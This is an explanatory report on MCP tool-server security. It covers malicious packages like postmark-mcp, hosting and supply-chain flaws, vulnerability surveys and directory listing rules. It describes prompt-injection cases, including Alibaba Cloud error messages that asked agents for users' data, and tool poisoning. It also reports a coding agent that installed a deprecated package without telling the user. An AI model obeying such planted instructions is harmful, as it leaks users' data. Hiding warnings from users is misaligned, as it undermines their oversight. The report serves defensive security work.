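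Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers exploit. The LiteLLM flaw scored 8.2 or 8.8, depending on who rated it, while the web-fetching server's SSRF flaw scored 9.2 and has no known exploitation. LiteLLM may have been a more attractive target because one gateway leads to many tools. The security company Wiz set up decoy systems and recorded attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers, including credential theft and attempts to mine cryptocurrency, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). The decoys show that attackers are looking for these systems, but not how many real companies they have breached.

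Customers should first fix the flaws listed in CISA's catalogue, but they should take little reassurance from a flaw's absence. CISA lists only flaws that have a CVE number, the standard public identifier, and neither the Python login flaw nor the Laravel flaws had one when their advisories came out.

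## How can a customer tell that a server is genuine and unchanged?

A vendor's patches protect only customers running its code, and customers can be wrong about whether they are running it. How easily they can check depends on where they got the server.

### What each route verifies

Suppose the support manager wants an agent to send email through the company's email provider. If the provider runs a remote server, the manager can copy its web address from the provider's documentation. The server's certificate confirms that the client has reached the provider's domain. The manager can't tell from the certificate what code is running there, and the provider can change that code at any time.

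For a local server, the manager would usually download a package from a public collection such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). On npm, an ordinary name goes to the first account that claims it, regardless of who owns the trademark. A scoped name is better evidence because it begins with the name of an account or organisation, and only that account or organisation can publish under it.

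The MCP registry is a public catalogue where clients look up servers by name. Each entry points to a package or a web address. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) notes that anyone can publish an entry, and that the registry largely lacks the signatures and automatic malware checks that older package collections have added. A hosting service such as Smithery also runs other people's servers on its own machines.

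| Route | What the customer can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's web address | That the domain belongs to the vendor | What the server does, today or tomorrow |
| Package | Which account published it, and which version | Whether the account is the vendor's, and what other packages it pulls in |
| MCP registry | The entry's name, description and destination | What the tools do, and why a destination changed |
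| Code copied from GitHub | The owner's account and the code itself | Whether the project's popularity is real |
| Hosting service | Which server the service lists | How well the service protects customers' credentials |

### The package that copied every email

Postmark, an email delivery company, had an MCP server on GitHub in 2025. One of its employees had written it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. But the company had not published the server on npm, so the name `postmark-mcp` was available there.

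On 15 September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark uploaded a copy of the code to npm under that name. Two days later he released version 1.0.16, which added one line that sent him a blind copy of every email an agent sent through the server, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Koi, the security company that found the change, called this the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Postmark says the package stole users' emails, which makes the case a breach, although neither company named a victim.

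The agent had no sign that anything was wrong, because the tool sent each message and reported success. Asking the user to approve each email would not have helped, since the server added the extra recipient after receiving the call.

Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 were stolen a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% led to active use, and counted each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi called this a guess, and only the download figure is a measurement. npm recorded 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, and some of those were presumably of the harmless early versions or came from automated systems.

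All 15 versions of the package came out within about two days, according to dates given by The Hacker News, though the case is often described as a long betrayal of trust. Koi wrote of a tool that can be legitimate "for months", and Postmark said the attacker had built trust over the 15 versions. The developer deleted the package the same month they came out, after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working.

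Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. It also told customers not to use packages presented as Postmark's unless they are listed in its documentation.

This advice helps customers who start from the documentation, but a developer who searched npm would have found a package with the right name and, at first, Postmark's own working code. Vendors could make such impersonation harder by claiming their obvious package names, even when they have nothing to publish yet.

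A package can still copy a genuine server's name. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) describes one that used the name of Anthropic's archived PostgreSQL reference server without the publisher's prefix. When installed, it sent details such as the machine's name to an outside address. This behavior would fit a researcher's experiment as well as a real attack, but OSV lists the package as malicious.

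### Real names and false popularity

A package published under a vendor's real name can still be malicious, so checking the name is not enough. Postman, which makes API testing tools and is unrelated to Postmark, publishes its MCP server under its own scoped name. OSV (2025) lists three versions of that package as malicious. They date from November 2025, when the Shai-Hulud attacks put harmful code into packages from several well-known companies.

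Popularity is even easier to fake. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported on 3 December that the security company Apiiro had found malicious servers posing as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked mass-produced. A bot had written nearly all the code changes, which made the projects look active. One of the operation's projects came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run on GitHub.

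On Windows, these servers installed malware that steals data and replaces cryptocurrency addresses the user copies with the attackers' own. In Apiiro's test, the malware started before the agent had called any tool, so the user never got a chance to refuse a call. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, but some of that may not have come from victims, and Apiiro published no victim count. Package scanners miss these servers because users copy them straight from GitHub.

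### When a registry entry changes

Kraishan collected every entry in the MCP registry in August 2026. The registry held 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, he compared each version's description, packages and web addresses with those of the previous version. Just over half had changed at least one of these, and 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

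These changes are "silent" only in that users aren't warned about them. The developers didn't hide them, since Kraishan found them by comparing public records. Most of these servers had only rewritten their descriptions, and a corrected spelling mistake presumably counts as a change.

A warning would matter most for the 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same registry name. A client that looks the server up by name may start sending the user's requests to the new host without notice. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the moves was malicious and thinks most were routine. But the registry record would look the same whether an honest developer switched hosting companies or a thief took over the developer's account.

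The registry can't show changes to a server's tools, because its format has no place to list them, and none of the 72,606 records contains such a list. A developer could change a tool that reads tickets so that it also deletes them, and the registry entry would look the same.

Reviewing a server only at installation doesn't detect later changes. Among the servers that changed, at least half first did so on the day they were published. Kraishan suggests that clients record a server's host and the package's fingerprint at first use, then warn the user if either differs later. He also wants the registry to require fresh consent when a server changes host. That seems reasonable, because only about 4% of the servers with several versions changed host in the registry's first year, so users would see few warnings and might read them.

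A saved copy of the tool list would help too, but it would not have caught `postmark-mcp`, because the line the developer added did not change the tools. The package's fingerprint would have changed, but a customer using a remote server has no package to compare.

Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding in his automated code scan. He interprets both as signs of immature development. But the comparison didn't adjust for code size, and larger projects had more findings, so a changed description is at best a weak reason to distrust a server.

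### Fixed versions that still change

A customer can pin a local server by configuring the host to run one exact version. This protects against a bad update to the server itself, but not necessarily against one to its dependencies, the other packages it needs.

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a pinned server in the lab of Corelight, a network security company. James Lagermann of Corelight found that the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had touched its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP library itself.

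The server's developers had supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and fingerprint of every dependency. The program that launched the server did not use it and instead downloaded whatever recent versions the server's requirements allowed. Any malicious release among them would have run with the server's access, and the servers on this workstation connected to systems such as the company's firewall.

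Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would download dependencies afresh, either at every launch or only when somebody reinstalled or rebuilt the server. Downloading at every launch is riskier because it gives an attacker many more opportunities. Corelight reported no malicious code in any of the 23. However, in June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud attack reached MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

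Corelight froze five servers by installing them once from their lock files, turning off update checks and starting them directly. None of the installed packages changed over two weeks and 457 launches.

But frozen code also misses fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. An application frozen in August 2026 would still have the login flaw that the MCP project fixed in its Python library in September. Lagermann says he checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one. A company that can't do something similar may be safer with a remote server, which the vendor updates, though it would have less control over changes.

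### Agents that install abandoned servers

Sometimes the AI agent chooses the server. When a developer tells a coding agent to set up a GitHub connection, the agent has to pick a package, and it may pick one that it learned about in training but that the maintainers have since abandoned.

Glow Labs, a security research group, studied transcripts of real coding sessions in which AI agents chose MCP servers that no longer get security updates. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes one session in which the agent chose an old Anthropic reference server over GitHub's own. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the name from the model's training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package.

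The 98% figure covers only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server, so it doesn't measure how often agents do that. Glow Labs found the pattern in several companies' coding agents, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow Labs also found four high-severity vulnerabilities in the old reference servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Text planted by an attacker could make the agent use the server to run any program on the user's machine, although the user had approved only browsing. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025, and they will not patch it. Nobody has reported an attack using the flaw.

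People and automated systems have downloaded these packages from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. The maintainers said they would consider marking the browser package as deprecated, which makes npm display a warning during installation. The warning may have little effect when an agent installs the package. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

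Company security tools often miss these installations as well. The server doesn't appear in a project's list of dependencies, and the four flaws have no CVE numbers for a scanner to match. The makers of coding agents could block their agents from installing deprecated packages, but Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow points out that this works only if all of them do it. Meanwhile, a developer can avoid the problem by telling the agent to install the exact server named in the vendor's documentation.

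### A flaw in the company that hosts the servers

A customer may choose the right server, with unaltered code, and still be at risk from a vulnerability at the company that runs it. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian found one at Smithery, which hosted servers that other people had written.

To put a server on Smithery, its author submitted code and a configuration file, and Smithery built the server on its own machines. The build system did not check that the folder named in the configuration was inside the submitted project, so an author could make the system copy files from elsewhere on the build machine. One of those files held a credential for the cloud service where Smithery ran its customers' servers.

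That credential should only have let the build system store finished servers, but it also let anyone who held it run commands on more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. An attacker could have collected the keys that customers sent to those servers, and GitGuardian's researchers showed this by capturing a key on one of them. Many of those keys were long-lived.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential and released a partial fix the next day, then completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that an attacker had used the flaw. In its October account, it praised Smithery's response but warned that gathering so many servers in one place creates an attractive target.

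A faulty folder check is an ordinary mistake, and this one would have done much less damage if the credential had not had excessive access. The customers could not have spotted either problem, but they could have chosen a server run by the vendor itself where one existed, so that one fewer company held their keys.

### When the vendor sends the planted text

All these checks rely on the genuine vendor not trying to manipulate the customer's agent. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing company, confirmed that it had sent AI agents instructions to hand over information about their users' computers.

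The instructions arrived in error messages from Alibaba Cloud's ordinary API, not through an MCP server. The agent was calling the API through the company's official command-line tool. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer's agent had been making routine queries for about an hour when some of the replies came back with a long text written for an agent instead of the usual answer. The text contained a request for the user's login name, email address and internet address, along with the agent's task, instructions and list of tools.

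The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The case is an attempt to collect data, and nobody has shown that it led to an exposure or breach.

Alibaba Cloud explained its actions on 2 December through its customer service account on the Chinese platform Weibo. It said frequent calls from an agent had triggered a defence against abuse, and that it wanted the information only to tell suspicious automated traffic from normal use. It promised to take such measures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

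The explanation has gaps. In the developer's tests, a single request produced the text if it identified itself as coming from the official tool. His earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his connection, and another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, adds that a different target had sent the same text to a PortSwigger researcher's AI testing tool, and that the researcher published it about 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two incidents. Alibaba Cloud also hasn't confirmed that its promised change is in place.

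A cloud company has good reasons to look for abusive automation, but Alibaba Cloud also had a more honest way to identify some agents. Its *AI Mode* describes an optional setting that labels requests as coming from an agent. An abuser would leave that setting off, but they could also tell an agent to ignore the prompt or send false answers. Ordinary customers whose agents followed the prompt were the most likely to give up their data, and the company had not asked for their consent.

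The developer checked the certificate, as a careful customer should. The certificate was valid, which proved that the reply came from Alibaba's domain but not that an agent should obey it. Limiting the agent's network access to that domain would not have stopped the data from leaving either, because the reply contained instructions to send the answers there. Cornelißen concludes that the host has to restrict the agent, letting it read local files or send data only when the user's own task calls for it.

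## How common are weak tool servers?

Researchers have examined thousands of tool servers for weaknesses, and some results sound alarming. It is less clear how far they apply to vendors' own servers, because the samples came from open-source code, machines reachable over the internet, or public catalogues.

The early study *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned 1,899 open-source servers with a general code scanner and an MCP-specific one. It found ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and tool poisoning in 5.5%. In tool poisoning, a tool's own description contains instructions meant to mislead the model.

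Source code can't show whether anyone runs a server or whether its operator requires a login. Researchers have later contacted live servers and checked scanners' findings by hand. Zhou and colleagues reported on authentication in remote servers in May 2026. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* gives a count from the company's April scans. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports security tests on live servers found in July. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026), published in September, reports on OX Security's survey of public listings.

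| Study | Source of the servers | Method | Count | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines for internet-connected machines | Opened an MCP connection to each; tested the sign-in on a subset | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% required no authentication |
| Censys | Its own internet scans | Read each server's list of tools but ran none | 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses | 687 services advertised control of the machine they ran on |
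| Padilla | Eleven sources, including catalogues and internet scans | Ran automated tests; checked serious findings by hand | 640 confirmed servers, 414 audited | 68 reportable vulnerabilities; 91.8% of audited servers had no OAuth |
| OX Security, via Muncaster | Public registries | Looked up where the listed addresses lead | 15,465 listed servers, 5,095 hostnames | Over 2% of hostnames no longer led anywhere |

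### No OAuth or no authentication?

Padilla's 91.8% is the easiest of these figures to misread because it counts servers without OAuth, including those that require an API key. Padilla calls these servers "unauthenticated" in the discussion, but in the third of the four July scans, only 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed tools without requiring any credential.

The figure is also higher because Padilla tested only servers reachable without signing in, which would have excluded most servers with a working OAuth login.

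In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 40.55% of servers had no authentication and were open to everyone, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Nearly 70% therefore lacked OAuth, but that figure includes the servers that used a fixed token or key.

Some open servers offer only public information, so an open server isn't necessarily dangerous. When Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data. One, however, exposed a customer database that its operator had intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Because there are thousands of open servers, even a low rate of serious cases is worrying.

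Servers that use OAuth can be unsafe too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. On 114 of the servers, anyone could register a client and choose any address to receive its sign-in codes. An attacker could then obtain a victim's code by persuading the victim to approve a misleading request.

That result applies only to the OAuth servers tested. The researchers started with 2,428 and kept only those that appeared to let clients register themselves, because they couldn't automate tests of the others. This meant that every server they tested appeared to have the feature that proved weakest. They also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may well have been more secure.

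*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reported that 88% of some 5,200 open-source servers require credentials, and that 53% rely on long-lived secrets such as API keys. This is compatible with Zhou's 40.55%, because some servers hold credentials but ask callers for none, so any caller can use the stored ones, as in the earlier Slack example.

### Listed, reachable and in use

A catalogue may list a server that no longer exists. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects from six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned.

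OX Security's survey mostly describes what happens to server listings. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article OX contributed to The Hacker News, reports that 2.3% of hostnames no longer lead anywhere. Six of these hostnames were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from any agent whose user had not removed the old server. Another 0.45% of hostnames, or about 23, sent traffic through services that people commonly use to make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet.

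OX also reported that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States. That matters to a company that must keep its data in the country, though a German company might worry more about the machines inside the United States. None of these figures measures flaws in code. The number of registries is also uncertain, since OX's article says five and Muncaster names three.

On 28 April, four days after it began collecting the data, Censys counted 12,520 reachable servers, meaning servers that respond when a stranger connects. By 6 May it had counted more than 21,000. Some of the increase presumably came from existing servers that its scanners hadn't found earlier. Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit*, published the same month, put the number of exposed servers at 1,467, up from 492 in the company's first scan. The two companies must have counted different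 things or used different methods.

Censys's count of 12,520 also can't be turned into a percentage of all remote servers, because its scan couldn't read the tools of servers that properly required OAuth. Many of the services were copies, including 319 that had an identical set of tools and belonged to a single family of local civic projects. Censys warned that a tool with an alarming name may not work, or may require a token when someone calls it.

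None of the four studies measured whether real people's agents were connected to the servers. Padilla's scans suggest that many reachable servers are short-lived, because 193 of the 464 found on 21 July were gone three days later. Those that Padilla's software rated critical tended to last longer, with only nine of 41 gone.

Adding the three studies' counts together would give a less reliable figure, because the same server could appear in all three. Padilla searched the two engines that Zhou and colleagues had used, as well as Censys's data.

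### What do 68 vulnerabilities in 414 servers mean?

Padilla's 68 vulnerabilities in 414 audited servers come to about 16 per 100 servers. The share of vulnerable servers may be lower than 16%, because one server can have several flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) lists 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. If Padilla's were spread in the same way, they would affect about 58 servers, or 14%.

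Flaws can also cluster much more tightly. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 100 servers and confirmed 19 flaws that arise only when someone uses several of a server's tools in sequence. All 19 were in nine of the servers. If Padilla's 68 flaws clustered as tightly, they would affect about 32 servers, or 8%.

The true share could also be higher than 16%. Padilla filed each vulnerability as an advisory about a piece of software, and several audited servers may have run the same software. The automated tests may have missed flaws too. Padilla worked alone and acknowledges that confirmation bias could have affected the manual checks, so ideally another team would repeat them.

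### Automated findings shrink when people check them

Source code studies can cover far more servers than live tests, but their results depend heavily on who checks the findings. Zha and colleagues used language models and conventional code analysis to examine 10,121 servers collected in mid-2025, which produced 27,123 reports. They tried to reproduce all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124.

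The 83% success rate may not apply to the whole collection, so it doesn't support an estimate of 22,000 vulnerabilities. The sample looks unusual, with 1.5 reports per server against 2.7 in the full collection. Zha and colleagues also caution that their reports don't measure how common vulnerabilities are.

Other scanners did worse on the same 100 servers. The researchers could confirm only 19% of the reports from Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, and 37% of those from a scanner made by the Chinese technology company Tencent. But Tencent's scanner also found 43 real flaws that Zha's system missed. Scanners can evidently raise many false alarms and still miss real flaws, so the percentages from Hasan and colleagues are best treated as rough.

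*Hunt Them All*, a Trend Micro study by Oliveira and Fiser, had the sharpest drop from flagged to confirmed vulnerabilities. An AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 code repositories, and a second pass left just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to another AI agent, which kept 438. Human reviewers confirmed 93 of those.

Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 3.1% to 8.6% of the repositories contain an exploitable vulnerability. Their central estimate of about 770 repositories is miscalculated, because they multiplied 19,000 repositories by 4.1%, which is the share of flagged flaws that were real (93 of 2,287). Applying that share to the 15,000 flagged flaws gives about 610 real ones, and some repositories presumably have more than one. The range may still be about right, because the AI agents could have discarded or overlooked real flaws.

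Oliveira and Fiser's 610 flaws in 19,000 repositories come to about three per 100, while Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 in 100 servers. Differences between the servers are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Oliveira and Fiser dismissed many findings that would give an attacker nothing new, for instance because the server already allowed the same action elsewhere. Zha and colleagues assumed that an attacker could call a server's tools and counted what the attacker could then make them do. Both approaches are defensible, but readers can't tell from the word "vulnerable" in a headline which one the researchers used.

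### Who is doing the counting?

Several of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in security. Censys sells products for finding and managing machines exposed to the internet, OX Security sells an application-security platform, and Trend Micro sells security products. Zhou and colleagues work at universities, and Padilla is an independent researcher who released the testing software as open source.

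A count can be accurate even if the company publishing it has a commercial interest. Censys gave several reasons why its figure might overstate the danger, including that many of the servers could be hobby projects. OX was less restrained, titling its report *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance* although it had analysed 5,095 hostnames, most of which worked.

Muncaster also cites OX's April claim that a design flaw in MCP could expose up to 200,000 vulnerable "instances". Censys found 12,520 reachable services that month. Both numbers could be right, since many servers run on private machines that an internet scan can't detect, but OX's figure is an upper limit and the actual number could be much lower. Anthropic said the behaviour OX had criticized was expected.

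### Do the samples describe vendors' own servers?

Most of the survey figures probably don't describe vendors' own servers. None of the four main studies from 2026 separates official servers from community ones, and neither do the headline results from Hasan and colleagues. OX describes the servers in its survey as community-published.

Internet scans are also likely to miss the servers that matter most to vendors' customers. The remote servers of Asana, Atlassian and Notion require a sign-in, so Censys's scan would not normally have listed their tools. In these studies, a server that many companies use counts the same as a student's experiment.

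Censys found 166 services that connect to business software such as Jira, Slack and Salesforce, but it sorted them by the names of their tools, not by publisher. It also described a service, apparently from a third party, for a Qatari food delivery app. Trend Micro found critical vulnerabilities in servers for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and described both servers as unofficial.

Evidence about official servers is scattered. Oliveira and Fiser name the seven most active repositories in which they confirmed exploitable vulnerabilities. Two appear to be official because they belong to accounts with company names, Dremio (a data company) and MiniMax (an AI developer). Zhou and colleagues do not name the OAuth servers they describe in detail, but one handles error monitoring, another manages database projects and a third edits documents in a workspace. Those sound like commercial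 products, and several vendors confirmed the researchers' reports.

Akamai reviewed about 300 official servers, the closest thing to a survey of them, and reported vulnerabilities in three. That 1% rate is not directly comparable to the 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues, because the two teams used different tools and looked for different faults. Finding out whether vendors do better would require running the same tests on both groups of servers and checking the results by hand.

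Vendors' servers may well have a lower rate of flaws, since many vendors have security staff and a reputation to protect. But that wouldn't necessarily mean less harm, since a single Asana bug in 2025 affected more than twice as many customers as there were servers in Padilla's audit.

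## What practices are becoming the baseline?

Nobody has measured whether vendors' own servers are safer than others, so customers have to judge a server by comparing its design with published advice from the US National Security Agency, the protocol's maintainers and two security groups. These groups agree on many points, but none of them can make a vendor comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have slightly more influence because they can refuse to list a server in their directories.

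### Who wrote the advice, and for whom?

NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center released *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026) on 20 May for organisations that use MCP in production or for high-stakes work. The agency produced the guidance as part of its work for US national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, but anyone can use it. NSA offers the advice "as is", with no penalty for ignoring it.

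The NSA recommends giving each server only the access it needs, running tools in a sandbox, filtering outgoing connections and logging every call. It also advises companies to scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers. It describes security gateways that can interpret MCP traffic as limited and still maturing.

Some details of NSA's guidance are less reliable. In Invariant's GitHub demonstration, GitHub's tools worked normally, and an issue filed by a stranger misled the model into leaking data. NSA lists the demonstration among its "real-world" security issues but attributes the leak to malicious or compromised tools. NSA also advises customers to "always prefer" a local server for private data. This makes sense for files on a company's own machines but helps much less with data that Asana or Supabase already holds. A local server also has the client's privileges on the user's computer.

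The Model Context Protocol (MCP) best-practices page is for developers who build sign-in flows, companies that run servers, and security professionals who assess them. It has many firm requirements, but a server that breaks one will usually still run. The specification's overview says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The other side of a connection can enforce some rules if it can check them. For instance, a client can refuse an authorization server that doesn't advertise PKCE, but it can't find out whether a tool server keeps logs.

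OWASP, the non-profit known for its list of the ten most critical web application risks, has started a similar list for MCP. According to LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / MCP Top 10*, the first beta version pairs ten risks with 30 controls. The risks include authentication failures, scope creep, gaps in audit records, and "shadow" servers that staff set up without approval. The list was still in beta in May 2026, and OWASP has no authority over the protocol, although Kumar (2026), in *OWASP MCP Top 10*, calls the list the first "official" security framework for MCP.

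A March paper by the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, separates familiar threats that AI makes worse from new ones and proposes defences for each. The NSA cites both the coalition's work and the protocol's own documents, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than independent reviews would be.

### The practices compared

The table compares the NSA and MCP documents with the conditions for a directory listing in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* and Anthropic's review criteria. "Absent" means the documents contain no such rule.

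| Practice | NSA | Model Context Protocol | OpenAI listing | Anthropic listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-specific sign-in | Partly: find servers with no login | Optional, with strict rules where used | Absent | Required if tools act on a user's account |
| Narrow scopes | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Absent |
| Read-only by default | Absent | Recommended for the first token | Absent | Absent |
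| Separation from production data | Partly: keep sensitive and public data apart | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Approval of consequential actions | A concern, with no recommendation | Recommended | Partly: risk labels required | Risk labels required; Claude asks before destructive calls |
| Validation of outgoing requests | Recommended | Partly required | Absent | Absent |
| Logging | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
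| Version control of tool definitions | Partly: keep an inventory with versions | Absent | Required: changes wait for checks | Absent |
| Incident notice to customers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, though developers must respond promptly to security issues |

Narrow scopes come closest to a consensus. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a client's first token cover only low-risk actions such as reading, and that the server request more permissions when the user needs them. Its list of common mistakes includes using wildcard scopes and bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts. Supabase falls short of that standard by telling customers who create an OAuth app by hand to grant write access to every available scope.

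The rules on outgoing requests don't specifically cover the kind that vendors have recently handled insecurely. Model Context Protocol requires clients that run on a server to have protections when they fetch sign-in addresses. But the flaws that Google and JPMorgan fixed were in tool servers that fetched other addresses, and only the general requirement to validate inputs covers those. Syed's draft for the IETF, the internet standards body, would require servers to treat every input to a tool call as untrusted. The draft is not binding, but this rule would be a useful addition.

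The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show users the inputs of a tool call before sending it, to prevent leaks. In the Supabase demonstration, this would have shown the developer the stolen credentials before the agent posted them, but it would have helped only if the developer had read them.

### What vendors actually ship

User-specific sign-in is already widespread. All seven vendors compared earlier let people connect with their own account or token, although shared accounts and long-lived keys remain in use. Most also offer some way to narrow access, but usually leave the customer to do it.

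Database vendors differ on whether access should be read-only by default. AWS's Postgres server, CockroachDB and Couchbase block writes by default, while Supabase, Neon and MongoDB require customers to turn that protection on. For Asana or Atlassian, a read-only default would disable much of what customers want an agent to do.

Logging is less consistent. The NSA recommends recording the exact inputs of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a fingerprint of the result. Atlassian's log can show that an agent edited a ticket but may not show what the agent wrote. Exasol's server keeps no log.

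Separation between agents and production data is mostly not enforced. Supabase and Neon make it easy to create a separate database for development, but both still let customers connect an agent to the production one. User approval is also unreliable because it depends on the host, and Majeed and colleagues found that many hosts never prompt the user.

The Agentic AI Foundation describes the baseline as "ordinary least privilege" and recommends separate routes for reading and writing. Its example is GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run GitHub's server in read-only mode, send writes through a separate job with its own permissions, and use a list of allowed tools. Few vendors offer anything like this careful design, but Noma demonstrated the GitLost leak in the same product, so separating the routes doesn't by itself prevent private data from leaking.

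### What a directory listing requires

A directory is a catalogue inside an AI application where users find servers to connect. OpenAI's directory serves both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Developers must verify their identity or business before submitting a server, and OpenAI rejects products that are mainly unofficial connectors to another company's service. A server may request only the permissions it needs and may not collect passwords, API keys, payment card data or protected health information.

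OpenAI also requires every tool to carry three MCP labels showing whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy data, and whether it interacts with the outside world. MCP doesn't verify these labels, but OpenAI compares them with what the tool does and can reject a mismatch. A developer quoted one such rejection in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The developer's name also didn't match the verified account. OpenAI has since stopped requiring a written justification for each label, though its *Remote MCP server review requirements* still mentions justifications.

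Anthropic's rules put more weight on how developers divide their tools. Anthropic rejects a tool that can send both read and write requests to a web API, even if its description explains which requests are safe. Developers must split such a tool so that users can approve reading without also approving writing. The rule concerns web requests, so it is unclear how it applies to a tool that can run any SQL command. An older Anthropic FAQ attributed 30% of rejections to missing labels, which suggests that many developers had not thought about labels until a reviewer rejected their submission.

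Claude can run a tool labeled read-only without confirmation, but it always prompts the user for one labeled destructive. But Anthropic lists most servers as "Community" connectors after only an automatic scan. It may later test the tools of servers it considers especially useful and mark those servers "Verified", though it states that this status "isn't a security audit".

Anthropic also doesn't ask developers to prove that they control the server's domain, but says that the open MCP registry does. That proof links a registry entry to the domain's owner, but anyone can buy a domain, and the check doesn't cover the server's code.

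Refusing a listing is a fairly weak punishment because it only makes a server harder to find. Both companies still let users connect to unlisted servers. Identity checks like OpenAI's would probably have kept the publisher of `postmark-mcp` from posing as Postmark, but he published on npm, where no such check applied. Still, directories reach developers who would never read an NSA document, and a developer who wants a listing has to correct the labels first.

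### When a listed server changes

A review covers a server only as it was on the day of the review. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 listed connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them (37%) changed, gaining 1,686 tools in total. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24, and from no destructive tools to four. PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes, and its headline counts a reworded description the same as a new tool that deletes files. More worryingly, 21 read-only connectors gained tools that write. That is under 1% of those tracked, but a company may have approved those connectors because they couldn't write.

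OpenAI now checks for changes periodically. Users don't get a new tool until it passes automated checks, and if a developer alters an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps the old definition until the new one passes. A server that moves to a different host needs a new listing and a new review, which addresses the silent moves Kraishan found in the MCP registry.

Anthropic lets developers add or change tools on their own servers without resubmitting anything, but it handles a change of address more cautiously. When a developer moves a listed server, existing users stay connected to the old address until they remove the connector and add it again.

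OpenAI's approach is safer, but it stores the tool's definition and not the server's code, so it would not detect a change like the one in `postmark-mcp`. The published process also does not include asking customers to consent again. An accurately labeled tool for sending email could pass every check and still surprise a company that had approved the connector as read-only.

The NSA criticises this kind of unapproved change but recommends only that companies keep an inventory of versions. A company can go further by using a gateway. For example, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification includes comparing tool definitions with a saved copy and rating how serious each change is.

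### Should the safe setting be the default?

Safe defaults protect more customers than optional limits do, because few customers turn on limits such as GitHub's read-only mode. Starting with few permissions is also less inconvenient than it used to be, because a server can now ask for an extra permission when the user needs it.

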